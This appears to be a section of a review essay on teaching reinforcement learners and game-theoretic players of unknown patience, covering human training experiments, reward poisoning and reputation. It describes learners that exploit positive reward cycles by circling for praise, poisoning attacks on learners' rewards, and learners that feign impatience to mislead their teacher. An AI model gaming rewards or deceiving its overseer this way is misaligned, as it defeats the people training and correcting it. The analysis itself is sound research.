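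The starting position makes the task harder because a dog that goes straight home never visits the other three tiles and so learns nothing about them. The trainer first has to drive it away from home, by punishing steps to the right or rewarding steps to the left, and then reverse this teaching on the way back.

Some participants trained Q-learners with a learning rate of 0.9 and a discount factor of 0, 0.1, 0.45 or 0.9. Others trained "action signaling" learners, which treat feedback as an evaluation of the last action and ignore what comes after it. One version adds up the feedback for each action on each tile, and the other averages it. All the dogs explored with probability 0.1, and a squirrel appeared whenever a dog explored, so that participants could tell exploratory steps from deliberate ones.

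Every participant could see the dog's current Q-values, drawn as arrows. About half could also preview how the arrows changed as they moved the slider, before committing to a value.

### Why patience doesn't slow down an expert

Chuang and colleagues prove that the discount factor makes no difference to a teacher who sees the Q-values, knows the update rule and can give rewards of any size. The minimum number of steps she needs on average, called the *teaching dimension*, is the same for any two Q-learners that initially rank their actions in the same order.

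The proof relies on the fact that each step changes only one Q-value. To move that Q-value to a chosen number q, the teacher gives the reward

r = [q − (1 − α) · Q(s, a)]/α − γ · max Q(s′, a′)

The last term cancels the learner's discounted future value. Suppose two dogs have the same Q-values, but one has a γ of 0 and the other a γ of 0.9. Each has just taken an action with a Q-value of 0 and reached a tile whose best Q-value is 0.5. To raise the action's Q-value to 0.45, the teacher gives the first dog a reward of 0.5 and the second a reward of 0.05. Both dogs then rank their actions in the same order, so they will behave identically if they also make the same random choices. By repeating this at every step, the teacher can take both dogs through the same training. The best plans for the two dogs are therefore equally fast.

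In their simulations, the best plan took 11 steps on average. The plan was to drive the dog to the far left with as little feedback as possible, then teach it to go right from each tile.

### How well people did

The results for people were quite different.

| Learner | Dogs trained successfully, with preview | Without preview |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learner, γ = 0 | 51% | 47% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.1 | 47% | 47% |
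| Q-learner, γ = 0.45 | 37% | 35% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.9 | 22% | 25% |
| Action signaling, sum of feedback | 30% | 33% |
| Action signaling, average of feedback | 27% | 26% |

People successfully trained about half the dogs at γ = 0, but under a quarter at γ = 0.9. The preview did not significantly change the success rate, although it slightly reduced the average number of steps in successful training. That average was between 21 and 25 in every group, about twice the number required by the best plan.

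Participants adapted their feedback as the dog learned. Chuang and colleagues shuffled the feedback each participant gave for the same action on the same tile, then used it to train 1,000 simulated learners per participant. None of these learners learned the task.

The success rates exclude 203 dogs that learned in fewer than 11 steps, which Chuang and colleagues attributed to luck or a misunderstanding of the goal. This is questionable, because 11 is an average and even a perfect teacher would sometimes finish sooner. The exclusion removed more than a fifth of all successes, leaving about 700. The true gap between patient and myopic dogs is wider than the table shows if more of the excluded dogs had low discount factors, and narrower if more had high ones.

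### Do people assume that the learner is myopic?

Chuang and colleagues conclude that people expect a learner to be predictable, to ignore future rewards, and to respond strongly and immediately to feedback. The abstract of the conference version goes further, attributing the differences in human performance "solely" to a mismatch between the learner and people's idea of it, since all the learners are equally easy for the best possible teacher to teach.

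This doesn't follow, because a trainer might know that the dog looks ahead and still be unable to work out the right feedback. Similarly, a calculator multiplies large numbers as quickly as small ones, but people find large numbers harder, and not because they mistake them for small ones.

The limits on feedback are another possible explanation, because the proof allows rewards of any size. Suppose a participant gives full praise when the dog steps right from the third tile, and again when it later steps right from the second. She gives no feedback for its other steps. The dog then steps left from the third tile to the second, a step whose Q-value is still 0, and she gives the harshest punishment available, −1.

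| Discount factor | 0 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value of the punished step | −0.90 | −0.81 | −0.39 | +0.42 |

At γ = 0.9, the harshest punishment makes the step *more* attractive, because it leads to a tile where the dog expects more praise. Stepping right from the third tile still has a higher Q-value, 0.9, but the difference is much smaller than for a myopic dog. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that limited feedback could make the task impossible after heavy early rewards or punishments.

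An expert could easily avoid this problem, however, by scaling down her rewards. All Q-values start at zero, so dividing every reward in a plan by 50 also divides every Q-value by 50 and leaves the dog's choices unchanged. She can therefore fit any 40-step plan between −1 and 1. The limits only hurt a teacher who uses strong feedback early and later needs to give stronger feedback than the limits allow. This probably happened to some participants, and it would have hurt those with patient dogs most.

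The results with the preview are stronger evidence that a wrong idea of the learner doesn't explain every failure. Participants who had the preview could see how their feedback would change the current Q-value without knowing γ, and could move the slider until the arrows looked right. Yet people training patient dogs didn't succeed more often with it, so they may have had more trouble deciding which Q-values to aim for than predicting the effect of a reward.

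The action signaling learners also don't fit the explanation, because they ignore the future entirely and people still trained only 26% to 33% of them. They differ from the myopic Q-learner in how they treat old feedback. Suppose a trainer punishes a dog three times with −1 for stepping right, to drive it away from home, and later praises the same step with 1. The myopic Q-learner's estimate jumps from about −1 to 0.8. One action signaling learner averages its feedback, and its average rises only to −0.5. The other adds its feedback up, and its total is still −2. So a high learning rate seems to matter at least as much as a low discount factor in this task, but Chuang and colleagues didn't vary the Q-learners' learning rate.

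### Praise as a message

People may also not be thinking about the learner's future rewards at all. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, argue that people praise a learner to tell it that an action was right, rather than to give it a reward to accumulate. A myopic Q-learner responds to such praise much as the trainer intends, whether or not the trainer believes it is myopic. *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback* found that teachers who could use only praise and criticism tended to structure their feedback as communication.

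With a far-sighted learner, this habit can create a *positive reward cycle*, a loop that earns the learner more than finishing the task. Suppose a dog is one step from its house, where it gets a reward of 1 and the session ends. If it steps back, it gets nothing, and if it then steps forward, it gets a reward of 1 as praise for going the right way. Going straight in is worth 1. Stepping back and forward before going in is worth γ + γ², which is greater than 1 if γ is above 0.618. In that case the dog never goes in, because it faces the same choice each time it returns to the front of the house.

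Here teaching fails if the learner's discount factor is above a certain limit. The trainer can raise this limit by punishing the learner for stepping back. A punishment of 0.5 raises the limit to 0.823, and with a punishment of 1 the learner never gains from the loop.

Ho and colleagues asked people to train dogs on a nine-tile grid to follow a path beside a garden to a house. In the first experiment, 39 participants each gave feedback on 24 separate moves by different dogs. Of these participants, 36 gave feedback that contained at least one positive reward cycle, judged by their own answers about which combinations of punishments and rewards a dog would like.

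In a second set of experiments, participants trained a dog programmed to improve regardless of the feedback it received. After the dog had performed perfectly for seven days of the game, participants had reduced their rewards for correct steps along the path, but these still averaged about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. By then, the total reward for the longest loop the researchers had predicted was no longer clearly positive.

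In the final three experiments, each with 180 participants, the learners actually responded to feedback. People taught all of them to stay on the path, but could reliably teach the whole task only to learners that interpreted feedback as a message about the right action. Learners that maximised reward often kept circling to collect praise, and participants didn't reduce their praise when this happened. A simulated teacher that rewarded only the final step and punished mistakes succeeded with every type of learner, which shows that the task could be taught to all of them.

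This seems to contradict Chuang and colleagues' finding that action signaling dogs were harder to train than myopic Q-learners. But in their task, the trainer had to begin by punishing the right action or rewarding the wrong one. This misinforms a learner that takes feedback as a message, and the trainer has to correct it later. Ho and colleagues' task didn't require this, and their action signaling learners also used a more sophisticated method to infer what the teacher wanted.

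### Choosing a discount factor for human trainers

The designer of a learner can adapt it to the habits of the people who train it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) reported that nearly all earlier systems trained by people used lower discount factors than is usual in reinforcement learning, without explanation. Knox and Stone suspected the reason was that people give rewards generously. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) had found that people training a simulated robot gave more positive than negative feedback, and also used rewards to guide its future actions. In Knox and Stone's own earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more reward than punishment in total.

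In a test of the effect of the discount factor γ, 42 people trained an agent to walk to a goal in a grid of 30 cells. The shortest route took 19 steps. The agent built a model of the trainer's rewards and planned ahead with a γ of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The higher the discount factor, the fewer agents learned to reach the goal reliably. The difference between 0 and 0.9 was statistically significant, but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not. In 35 of the 42 learned reward models, at least one loop earned a positive total, so an agent with γ = 1 would have preferred circling forever to reaching the goal.

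In another test, Knox and Stone took the rewards that 19 people had given while training a myopic learner to drive a simulated car up a hill. They used models of these rewards to train learners with other discount factors. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 models produced the worst possible performance, and at γ = 1 all 19 did. The learners collected more predicted reward as they got worse at the task.

Some trainers in the grid experiment adjusted to their learner. At higher discount factors, the successful ones gave less praise relative to punishment. One person training an agent with γ = 0.9 said that the agent hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked.

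Setting γ to 0 avoids the loops, but the learner then can't plan towards a distant goal. If its usual route is blocked, it needs new feedback for every step of the detour. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2015) instead make the task continue after the learner reaches the goal. Suppose every forward step earns 1 and the learner returns to the start after finishing. At γ = 0.9, walking the route repeatedly is worth 10, while stepping back and forth is worth only 5.3 because every second step earns no reward. However, *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013) reports that generous feedback causes trouble even in continuing tasks if the learner updates its estimates mainly for nearby states.

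A trainer who doesn't know γ could also give no praise at all. If correct actions earn 0 and all others earn −1, following the plan is worth 0 and any departure from it is worth less. This holds for every discount factor, whether or not the task ends. Such feedback makes the right plan optimal but doesn't ensure that the learner discovers it. In the dog task, a trainer who only punished steps to the left would have a one in eight chance of teaching all four tiles before the dog turned back towards home. After that, she would have to wait for random steps to take the dog to the tiles it had missed.

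### How many steps teaching takes

Zhang, Bharti and colleagues (2021), in *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning*, worked out how long the best teacher needs in the hardest case. This time depends on what she controls besides the reward. In the table, S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and H the number of steps before the learner returns to the start. D is the distance to the state that is hardest to reach, ε is the probability that the learner explores, and p is the probability of the least likely possible move between states.

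| What the teacher controls | Steps needed in the hardest case |
|---|---|
| Reward, state and the learner's action | S |
| Reward and state | S(A − 1) |
| Reward, and which of the possible next states occurs | Of order SAH · (1/(1 − ε))^D |
| Reward only | Of order SAH · (1/((1 − ε)p))^D |

With full control, she can put the learner in each state once and give it a large enough reward for the right action. If the learner chooses its own actions, she may have to discourage every wrong action first, which takes A − 1 visits per state on average. The large increase comes from having to wait for the learner to reach a state on its own. With ε = 0.1 and D = 20, the last factor in the third row is about 8. If some moves also succeed only half the time, the corresponding factor in the fourth row is about 8.6 million.

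None of these formulas includes the discount factor, because the teacher knows the update rule, sees the Q-values and can give rewards of any size. Training also ends as soon as the learner has the right plan, which it then keeps. The dog experiment used the same test of success. In a repeated game, the learner usually keeps learning, so the teacher also has to make sure that the learner's good behaviour lasts.

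### Reward poisoning

The same mathematics describes an attacker who tampers with a learner's rewards to make it behave as she wants. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) notes that such reward poisoning is also called policy teaching. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) models the attack as a decision process one level above the learner's, much as Brafman and Tennenholtz modeled teaching, and uses deep reinforcement learning to find effective attacks.

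Early attacks on Q-learners required the attacker to know both the learner and its environment. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents U2, an attack for someone who starts out knowing neither. The attacker faces a series of learners and assumes only that each uses a no-regret algorithm. U2 performs nearly as well as the best attack by someone with full knowledge. But a no-regret guarantee still depends on some way of adding up present and future rewards, so the learner's patience still matters.

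Patience can protect a learner against some attacks. Suppose one action gives a learner a reward of 10 in the next round, and an attacker offers an immediate reward for choosing a different action. The offer must exceed 1 if γ is 0.1, but 9 if γ is 0.9. If the attacker doesn't know γ, an offer of 10 is always enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, patience made the learner easier to exploit because the teacher could influence it only through later rounds.

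An attacker may be unable to make such an offer if rewards are capped. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) characterises when attacks can succeed in linear Markov decision processes, a mathematically simple class of environments, if the attacker can replace each reward only with a number between 0 and 1. If she doesn't know the environment, she first steers the learner towards the target behaviour with temporary rewards, then penalises departures from it. The guarantee for this method covers only the part of the environment where she has certified her estimates.

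*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) considers learners that adapt to a new task from a record of recent interactions. The attacker can corrupt the reward in only a fraction of time steps and wants to lower the learner's total reward, not teach it a particular plan. Some attackers choose the false reward using only the latest state, action and reward, while others also use the learner's past interactions.

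## Players who reason about each other's patience

The learners discussed so far change their behaviour in response to the rewards they receive. A player who reasons can also form beliefs about the other player, including how patient she is, and revise them after each move. He may then refuse to cooperate even though he values the future highly, because he doubts that she does.

Maor and Solan studied this problem in a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays each player 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 4 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. Each player knows their own discount factor γ but has only beliefs about the other's. To keep the analysis manageable, Maor and Solan let players either defect in every round or play grim trigger. When the discount factors are known, the patience threshold for grim trigger in this game is 1/3.

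### How confident a player has to be

Suppose a player thinks her partner will play grim trigger with probability p and will otherwise always defect. If she cooperates in the first round, she gives up 1 whatever he does, because she gets 3 instead of 4 or 0 instead of 1. In return, she gets 3 instead of 1 in every later round if he is cooperating. If he is not, both defect from the second round on and her first move makes no further difference. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting when

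p × 2γ/(1 − γ) ≥ 1, or p ≥ (1 − γ)/(2γ)

| Her discount factor | 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of cooperation she needs | 100% | 75% | 50% | 33% | 17% | 6% |

A player with γ = 0.9 will try cooperating even if she has little confidence in her partner, while a player with γ just above 1/3 must be nearly certain of hers. With Brafman and Tennenholtz's payoffs, the same calculation gives a minimum confidence of 7(1 − γ)/(4 + 12γ), which is 35% at γ = 0.5 and 5% at γ = 0.9.

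When discount factors are known, it matters only whether each player's is above or below the threshold. Here the exact value matters, because it determines how much doubt a player can tolerate. This also makes defection harder to interpret, since a partner with γ = 0.5 may defect simply out of pessimism. A teacher who took his defection as proof that γ is below 1/3 would give up on someone she could have persuaded.

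### Doubts about the other player's doubts

The probability p concerns what the partner will do, so he must both be patient and think that the other player will probably cooperate. His view of whether she will cooperate depends on what he believes about her patience, what he believes she believes about his, and so on without end.

In one of Maor and Solan's examples, each player's γ is equally likely to be 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and both players know this. If everyone with 0.5 or 0.75 cooperates, the chance of meeting a cooperator is two thirds, which is enough to make cooperation worthwhile for both groups, so the pattern sustains itself. If only players with 0.75 cooperate, the chance falls to one third. That is still enough for them but too low for players with 0.5, who defect, so this pattern also sustains itself. Universal defection does too. Players with the same discount factors and information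 can therefore behave in three different ways, depending on what they expect of each other.

More patient players may even defect where less patient ones can cooperate. In another example, players with γ = 0.75 are sure that their partner has 0.25, players with 0.25 are sure that their partner has 0.75, and players with 0.5 are sure that their partner also has 0.5. Only the players with 0.5 can cooperate. The most patient players defect because they are sure their partner is impatient.

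Even a small doubt about a partner's patience can raise the lowest γ at which anyone cooperates from 1/3 to 0.5. Suppose each player thinks that the other's γ is equally likely to lie anywhere within 0.01 of her own. A player at exactly 1/3 would cooperate only if she were certain that her partner's γ was above 1/3, but she thinks the chance is only 50%, so she defects. Players slightly above 1/3, up to about 0.343, also defect because they aren't confident enough. Everyone can work this out, so cooperating now requires enough confidence that the partner is above 0.343, which raises the lowest γ at which anyone cooperates to about 0.351. This reasoning repeats until the threshold reaches 0.5, where a player needs a 50% chance that her partner is more patient than she is and believes the chance is exactly 50%.

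Shrinking the margin of error from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the steps smaller, but they still lead to 0.5. Two players with γ = 0.45 would therefore both defect if they knew each other's discount factors only to within such a margin, although they would cooperate under grim trigger if they knew them exactly. They lack common knowledge of the discount factors, which means that both know the values, both know that both know them, and so on. Maor and Solan show that cooperation remains nearly as widespread as under full information if the players are almost certain of the discount factors, almost certain that the other is too, and so on at every level.

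This suggests that measuring γ more precisely, even with the tests described earlier, may help a teacher less against a reasoning opponent than against a Q-learner, because he also has to know what the opponent has found out.

### Revealing patience through moves

Players could try to solve this by using the first round to signal their patience. Every player with γ of at least 1/3 cooperates in that round, everyone else defects, and cooperation continues only if both players cooperated. Maor and Solan point out that patient players may refuse to signal. Suppose a player with γ = 0.5 thinks there is a 30% chance that her partner is patient. Signalling is worth 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.5 to her over the whole game, while defecting is worth 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.9. She therefore defects, and her partner wrongly concludes that she is impatient.

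The signal can work if only one player's patience is in doubt. In Maor and Solan's example, the first player is known to have γ = 0.5, while the second has either 0.5 or, more probably, 0.25. The first player defects in the first round. The second cooperates in that round if he is patient, and both then cooperate from the second round on. If he defects, both defect in every later round.

A patient second player accepts a payoff of 0 in the first round to get 3 in every later round. This is worth 3 in total, compared with 2 from defecting throughout. An impatient one could send the same signal and then defect in the second round for a payoff of 4. With γ = 0.25, this is worth only about 1.08 to him, while honest defection is worth 1.33. (The paper prints 2 for the last figure, a slip that doesn't affect the conclusion.)

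The first player loses nothing by using this test, since she was going to defect anyway. It also separates partners at a γ of exactly 1/3. Below that value, neither honest cooperation nor faking makes up for the lost point, and above it a partner who signals also wants to keep cooperating. In Brafman and Tennenholtz's game, cooperating against a defector yields 7 less than defecting, so only partners with γ of at least 0.304 would pass the equivalent test. A teacher who insisted on it would turn away partners with γ between 0.158 and 0.304, who would cooperate if she went first.

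When both players are uncertain, each may wait for the other to start cooperating. *Signaling and tacit collusion in an infinitely repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Harrington and Zhao, 2012) covers this case, with patient and impatient types who can communicate only through their moves. Harrington and Zhao find that the longer the players have gone without cooperating, the less likely they are to cooperate in the next round, and they may never start. Every round of mutual defection is evidence of impatience. Suppose a player gives her partner a 50% chance of being patient and thinks a patient partner would start cooperating in any given round with probability 30%. Her estimate falls to 41% after one round of defection and to 33% after two.

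### Starting small

Players can also test each other's patience at lower stakes. Maor and Solan contrast their model with one by Blonski and Probst, in which players choose between several levels of trust instead of just cooperating or defecting, and can build trust gradually. Work by Watson has a similar structure. *A Prisoners' Dilemma with Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Parilina and Tampieri, 2018) describes players in Watson's partnerships as starting with a low investment to learn about each other's patience.

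A calculation shows why low stakes help and why they can't be too low. Suppose that 30% of players have γ = 0.5 and the rest have γ = 0.25. At full stakes, patient players need a 50% chance of meeting a cooperator, so nobody cooperates. If all first-round payoffs are multiplied by s and later rounds are played for full stakes, cooperating in the first round lowers a player's payoff in that round by only s. For a patient player, the possible gain is 2 in every later round, which is worth 2 in total at γ = 0.5. She has a 30% chance of getting it, so she cooperates if s is at most 0.6.

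An impatient player may be tempted to cooperate in the first round and defect in the second, when the stakes are higher. If his partner is patient, this earns him 4 instead of 1 in the second round, a gain with an expected value of 0.3 × 0.25 × 3 = 0.225. He will therefore defect at once, revealing that he is impatient, if the first-round stake s is at least 22.5% of the full stake. If s is smaller, he will pretend to be patient in the first round. Patient players won't risk cooperating in the first round if s is above 60%, so any s between 22.5% and 60% separates the two groups.

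Even players willing to cooperate some of the time can have a reason to pretend to be more patient than they are. Parilina and Tampieri consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which conditions change at random between a good state and a bad state, and defection is more tempting in the bad state. Patient players can cooperate in both states, mildly patient players only in the good state, and impatient players in neither. A mildly patient player would like to pass as patient so that his partner cooperates in the bad state too, where he could defect against her.

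His incentive to do this grows with her initial confidence that he is patient. She can foresee this, so strong confidence makes full cooperation harder to reach. If the players have only one round to learn about each other, they end up cooperating only in the good state. If the learning period can be longer, full cooperation starts later. In Maor and Solan's model, by contrast, more confidence that the partner will cooperate always makes a player more willing to cooperate. The difference comes from the middle group, whose members are patient enough to imitate a good partner but not to be one.

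### Trading early rewards for late ones

If the players do know each other's discount factors, a difference between them can benefit both. An impatient player cares mostly about the first few rounds, and a patient one mostly about the many later ones. Lehrer and Pauzner (1999) showed in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences* that such players can trade payoffs across time and reach average payoffs that no mixture of the game's outcomes could give them.

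This example again uses Maor and Solan's payoffs, with a teacher who has γ = 0.95 and a partner who has γ = 0.5. Multiplying each player's discounted sum by 1 − γ puts the payoffs on the scale of a single round. Steady cooperation then gives both players 3. No fixed mixture of outcomes can give both players more than 3, because the two payoffs in a round never add up to more than 6.

Now suppose she lets him defect against her in the first round, so he gets 4 and she gets 0. After that both cooperate, except that she defects in one round in five on average, chosen by a random device they can both see. In these later rounds he averages 2.4 and she averages 3.2.

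| | First round | Average of later rounds | Discounted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner, γ = 0.5 | 4 | 2.4 | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 3.20 |
| Teacher, γ = 0.95 | 0 | 3.2 | 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 3.2 = 3.04 |

Both players do better than they would under steady cooperation. The first round carries half of the partner's total weight but a twentieth of the teacher's, so he gains much more from it than she loses.

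He might, however, take his 4 and then stop cooperating. Only the later rounds can keep him in the arrangement, because he keeps the 4 whatever he does next. If she answers any breach by defecting forever, he gains 1 in the round when he leaves and then gets 1 a round instead of an average of 2.4. He stays if 1.4γ/(1 − γ) ≥ 1, so γ must be at least 0.417. A partner with γ = 0.4 would accept steady cooperation, but in this arrangement he would take the early reward and leave.

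In general, each player's future payoffs must at every date be worth at least what that player could secure alone, a condition that Sugaya (2015) takes from Lehrer and Pauzner in *Characterizing the limit set of perfect and public equilibrium payoffs*. In this game, a player can always secure 1 by defecting. The most one-sided trade would give the partner 4 in each of the early rounds and 0 in each of the later ones. After the early rounds, the partner would do better by defecting, however high his γ. This is why Lehrer and Pauzner find that many mutually attractive trades cannot be sustained, no matter how patient the players are.

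People do make such trades in the laboratory. In *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023) had 204 participants play a repeated game in pairs. The game had two good outcomes, one paying the first player 6 and the second 1, and the other paying the reverse. If the two players failed to coordinate, both got 0. Each player had a separate probability of remaining in the game after each round, which served as that player's discount factor, and the pair could chat beforehand.

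When the probabilities were 0.3 and 0.9, the impatient player got the 6 for the first two or three rounds in nearly every game, and the patient player got it after that. Switching after two rounds is most efficient. It gives the impatient player an average of 5.55 and the patient player 5.05, although the payoffs in any single round add up to only 7. When the probabilities were 0.3 and 0.4, most pairs took turns, but the more impatient player nearly always went first. Even this small difference made coordination failures much rarer than when both players had 0.3.

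The experiment shows that people understand the trade, but it doesn't test whether they keep to it when they could gain by leaving. A player who abandons the agreed outcome gets 0 in that round instead of 1, so the impatient player had nothing to gain by leaving. The participants also knew each other's discount factors, whereas a teacher who has to guess γ risks giving the early reward to someone who will not stay.

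### A reputation for commitment

Uncertainty about the other player, so far mostly an obstacle, can also be useful to a teacher. Suppose her opponent thinks she might be committed to following one strategy regardless of her payoff. Even if she isn't, she can act as if she were, and he will become more convinced as he watches.

*Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (Pei, 2020) illustrates reputation with a seller who chooses a product's quality and a buyer who decides whether to trust her. Each cell gives the seller's payoff first.

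| | Buyer trusts | Buyer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **High quality** | 2, 1 | −1, 0 |
| **Low quality** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Low quality always earns the seller 1 more, so in a single round she supplies it, the buyer refuses, and both get 0. If she could commit to high quality, he would trust her and she would get 2. (Her Stackelberg value is even higher, at 2.5, because he would also trust her if she promised high quality slightly more than half the time.)

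Fudenberg and Levine showed in 1989 that a patient seller can earn nearly 2 a round from a series of myopic buyers, even if they think there is only a small chance that she is committed to high quality. Suppose they put this chance at 1% to begin with. A myopic buyer refuses only if he thinks high quality is less than 50% likely. If the seller supplies high quality in such a round, buyers must more than double their estimate of the chance that she is committed, because a committed seller was certain to supply it. After six such rounds the estimate exceeds 64%, and no later buyer refuses.

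The worst case for the seller is that all six refusals come at the start. She then gets −1 six times and 2 ever after, so her discounted average is at least

2γ⁶ − (1 − γ⁶) = 3γ⁶ − 1

where γ is the seller's own discount factor. This is 0.59 at γ = 0.9, 1.82 at γ = 0.99 and 1.98 at γ = 0.999. In general, if buyers start with a probability μ that she is committed, and refuse only when they think the committed action is less than q likely, she faces at most ln μ/ln q refusals.

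The buyers don't have to believe that commitment is likely, and the seller doesn't have to know exactly what they believe. But the method works only if a myopic opponent's best reply to the committed action is what the teacher wants. It gains her nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a myopic opponent defects even if he is certain she will cooperate.

The argument also relies on buyers seeing the seller's record. Pei studies markets in which each buyer sees what all earlier buyers chose, but only the seller's last few actions. In some equilibria the seller earns no more than in the worst equilibrium of a single round, however patient she is. Her patience slows the buyers' learning in these equilibria, because a very patient seller will supply high quality even for a small chance of winning the next buyer's trust. Letting buyers see a few more of her past actions doesn't solve the problem,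 nor does inspecting a small share of current products and warning buyers about the bad ones. Certifying the good ones does solve it, if nobody can forge the certificate.

A seller can build a reputation even if every possible type of seller maximises her own payoff. Pei (2021), in *Repeated Incomplete Information Games with Discounting*, analyses this case in a similar game where buyers don't know how much high quality costs the seller. She earns 1 when buyers trust her, minus the cost if she supplies high quality. Suppose the cost is either 0.2 or 0.5, and buyers trust her if high quality is at least 50% likely. If buyers knew the cost was 0.5, she could earn at most 0.5 a round. When they aren't sure, a very patient seller with that cost can earn up to about 0.67, because she can partly imitate the lower-cost type and still supply low quality some of the time.

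### Why patient opponents are harder to convince

Reputation provides a weaker guarantee against a patient opponent, even though patience made Q-learners easier to teach. Pei notes that Cripps and Thomas (1997) and Chan (2000) constructed equilibria between equally patient players in which the player with the reputation earns little, although her opponent sees everything she does.

A myopic buyer refuses only if he expects low quality in that round, but a patient buyer may expect high quality and refuse anyway because he worries about the later effects of trusting the seller. He might believe, for example, that an ordinary seller later takes advantage of trusting customers and treats wary ones better. If he expects trusting her now to lower his payoff by 0.2 in every later round, he gives up the immediate gain of 1 when 0.2γ/(1 − γ) exceeds 1, which means γ is above 0.833. Supplying high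 quality every time he refuses won't change his mind, because he already expected it and never finds out how she treats a customer who trusts her.

Later work by Cripps and Thomas (2003), summarised by Pei, shows that theory can predict little when both players are very patient. Apart from borderline cases, an equilibrium can come close to any outcome that leaves both players better off than they could ensure by themselves and gives no type of the informed player a reason to imitate another. Some of these outcomes are good for the teacher and others are bad for her.

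Schmidt (1993) showed that reputation still works against a patient opponent in games of "conflicting interests", provided the teacher is patient enough compared with him. In these games, the teacher's best commitment holds her opponent to the lowest payoff she can force on him. Refusing to give his best reply earns him even less in the current round, so he would do it only if he expected her to give in before long. Each round in which she holds firm weakens that expectation. Reputation is less reliable in the seller's game, which isn't of this kind because high quality gives a trusting buyer 1, more than the 0 he can secure by himself.

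Noise can restore the patient player's advantage in other games. Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues (1996) studied a patient player who observes her opponent's actions imperfectly, where the opponent is less patient but has a long horizon. She can get almost as much as she could by publicly committing to any of the strategies he considers possible. Because of the noise, she sometimes reacts to something he didn't do, so he sees how she responds to behaviour he would never have tried. Exploration likewise showed the Q-learners that faced tit-for-tat in 1996 how it responded to moves they would not otherwise have tried.

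Evans and Thomas (1997) obtained a strong result without noise by supposing that the teacher might be committed to punishments that get longer with each offence. Each time the opponent tests her, he sees a longer punishment and has more reason to expect the next one. A sufficiently patient teacher can then earn close to the highest payoff that still leaves the opponent with what he could secure alone.

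Escalation also seems well suited to a teacher who doesn't know her opponent's discount factor. With Maor and Solan's payoffs, one round of punishment deters defection if γ is at least 0.5, two rounds if it is at least 0.366, and permanent punishment if it is at least 1/3. If she adds a round of punishment after each defection, she will eventually reach a length that deters him, provided his γ is above 1/3. Her losses along the way are small if she is patient, but she gains nothing from them if his γ is below 1/3, and she can't tell in advance whether it is.

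### Teaching instead of learning

If a teacher can gain so much, it is unclear why anyone would choose to be a learner. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (Schipper, 2015) examines this question for *uncoupled* learning rules, which use a player's own payoffs and both players' past moves, but not the other player's payoffs. In every finite game, some of these rules lead to a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game when both players use them. In such an equilibrium, neither player could gain by changing only their own action.

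Schipper proves that no such rule is in a player's interest if the other player already uses it. In the game from *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, two learners would settle on Down and Left, which gives the first player 2. She can get 3 by always playing Up instead. The second player's rule doesn't take her payoffs into account, so it responds to her exactly as it would to someone for whom Up really is the better action. Against such a person, a rule that always finds the equilibrium must end up playing Right.

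Averaged over all games, a teacher can secure at least what she would earn by moving first and letting the learner respond, which is strictly more than she would get by learning. The result resembles Fudenberg and Levine's in that Schipper's learner can't tell which game the teacher is in, much as their buyers can't tell a committed seller from an ordinary one.

Schipper's result also means that these learning rules can't be evolutionarily stable. None is a best reply to itself, so a teacher who appeared among learners would do better than they do. But the result doesn't imply that everyone should teach, because two teachers who meet may each wait for the other to adapt.

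Learners are safe from a teacher in some exceptional games. These include games with an outcome that is better for both players than any other, and games that the players can solve by discarding each player's inferior actions once, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players would defect. Schipper measures success by long-run averages and expects similar results for sufficiently patient players. This refers to the patience of the player choosing whether to teach, since the learning rule is designed only to reach the equilibrium of a single round.

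## Learners who mislead their teacher

The teachers in Schipper's analysis gain because the learner follows a fixed rule and never considers what the teacher is trying to find out. A learner that does consider this can exploit the teacher's uncertainty. If she adjusts her demands or prices to its behaviour, it can behave badly now to get better treatment later.

To mislead its teacher, a learner has to predict how the teacher will respond. The Q-learners of 1996 could not plan that far ahead because their state recorded only the last pair of moves. The learners in this section know the teacher's method in advance and choose their best reply to it. They also need to be patient, because misleading the teacher lowers their reward now and raises it only later.

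### Acting impatient

Suppose a teacher in Brafman and Tennenholtz's game begins by demanding that the learner cooperate in every round while she defects in a random half of them. If the alternative is permanent punishment, a learner with γ = 0.9 accepts and a learner with γ = 0.3 refuses. The teacher doesn't know γ, so she plans to respond to a refusal by defecting for five rounds and then settling for ordinary cooperation.

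The teacher's retreat gives the patient learner a reason to refuse too. If it accepts, it gets −1.5 a round on average, a discounted total of −15 at γ = 0.9. If it refuses at the start, it gets 3.5 on average in that round, −6 in each of the next five, and 10 in every round after that, a discounted total of about 34.5. The teacher sees the same behavior she would have seen from an impatient learner, so she offers the same terms.

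She can prevent this by holding out for longer before she gives way, but a more patient learner can also wait longer.

| Learner's discount factor | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds of punishment needed to make refusal unprofitable | 6 | 14 | 128 |

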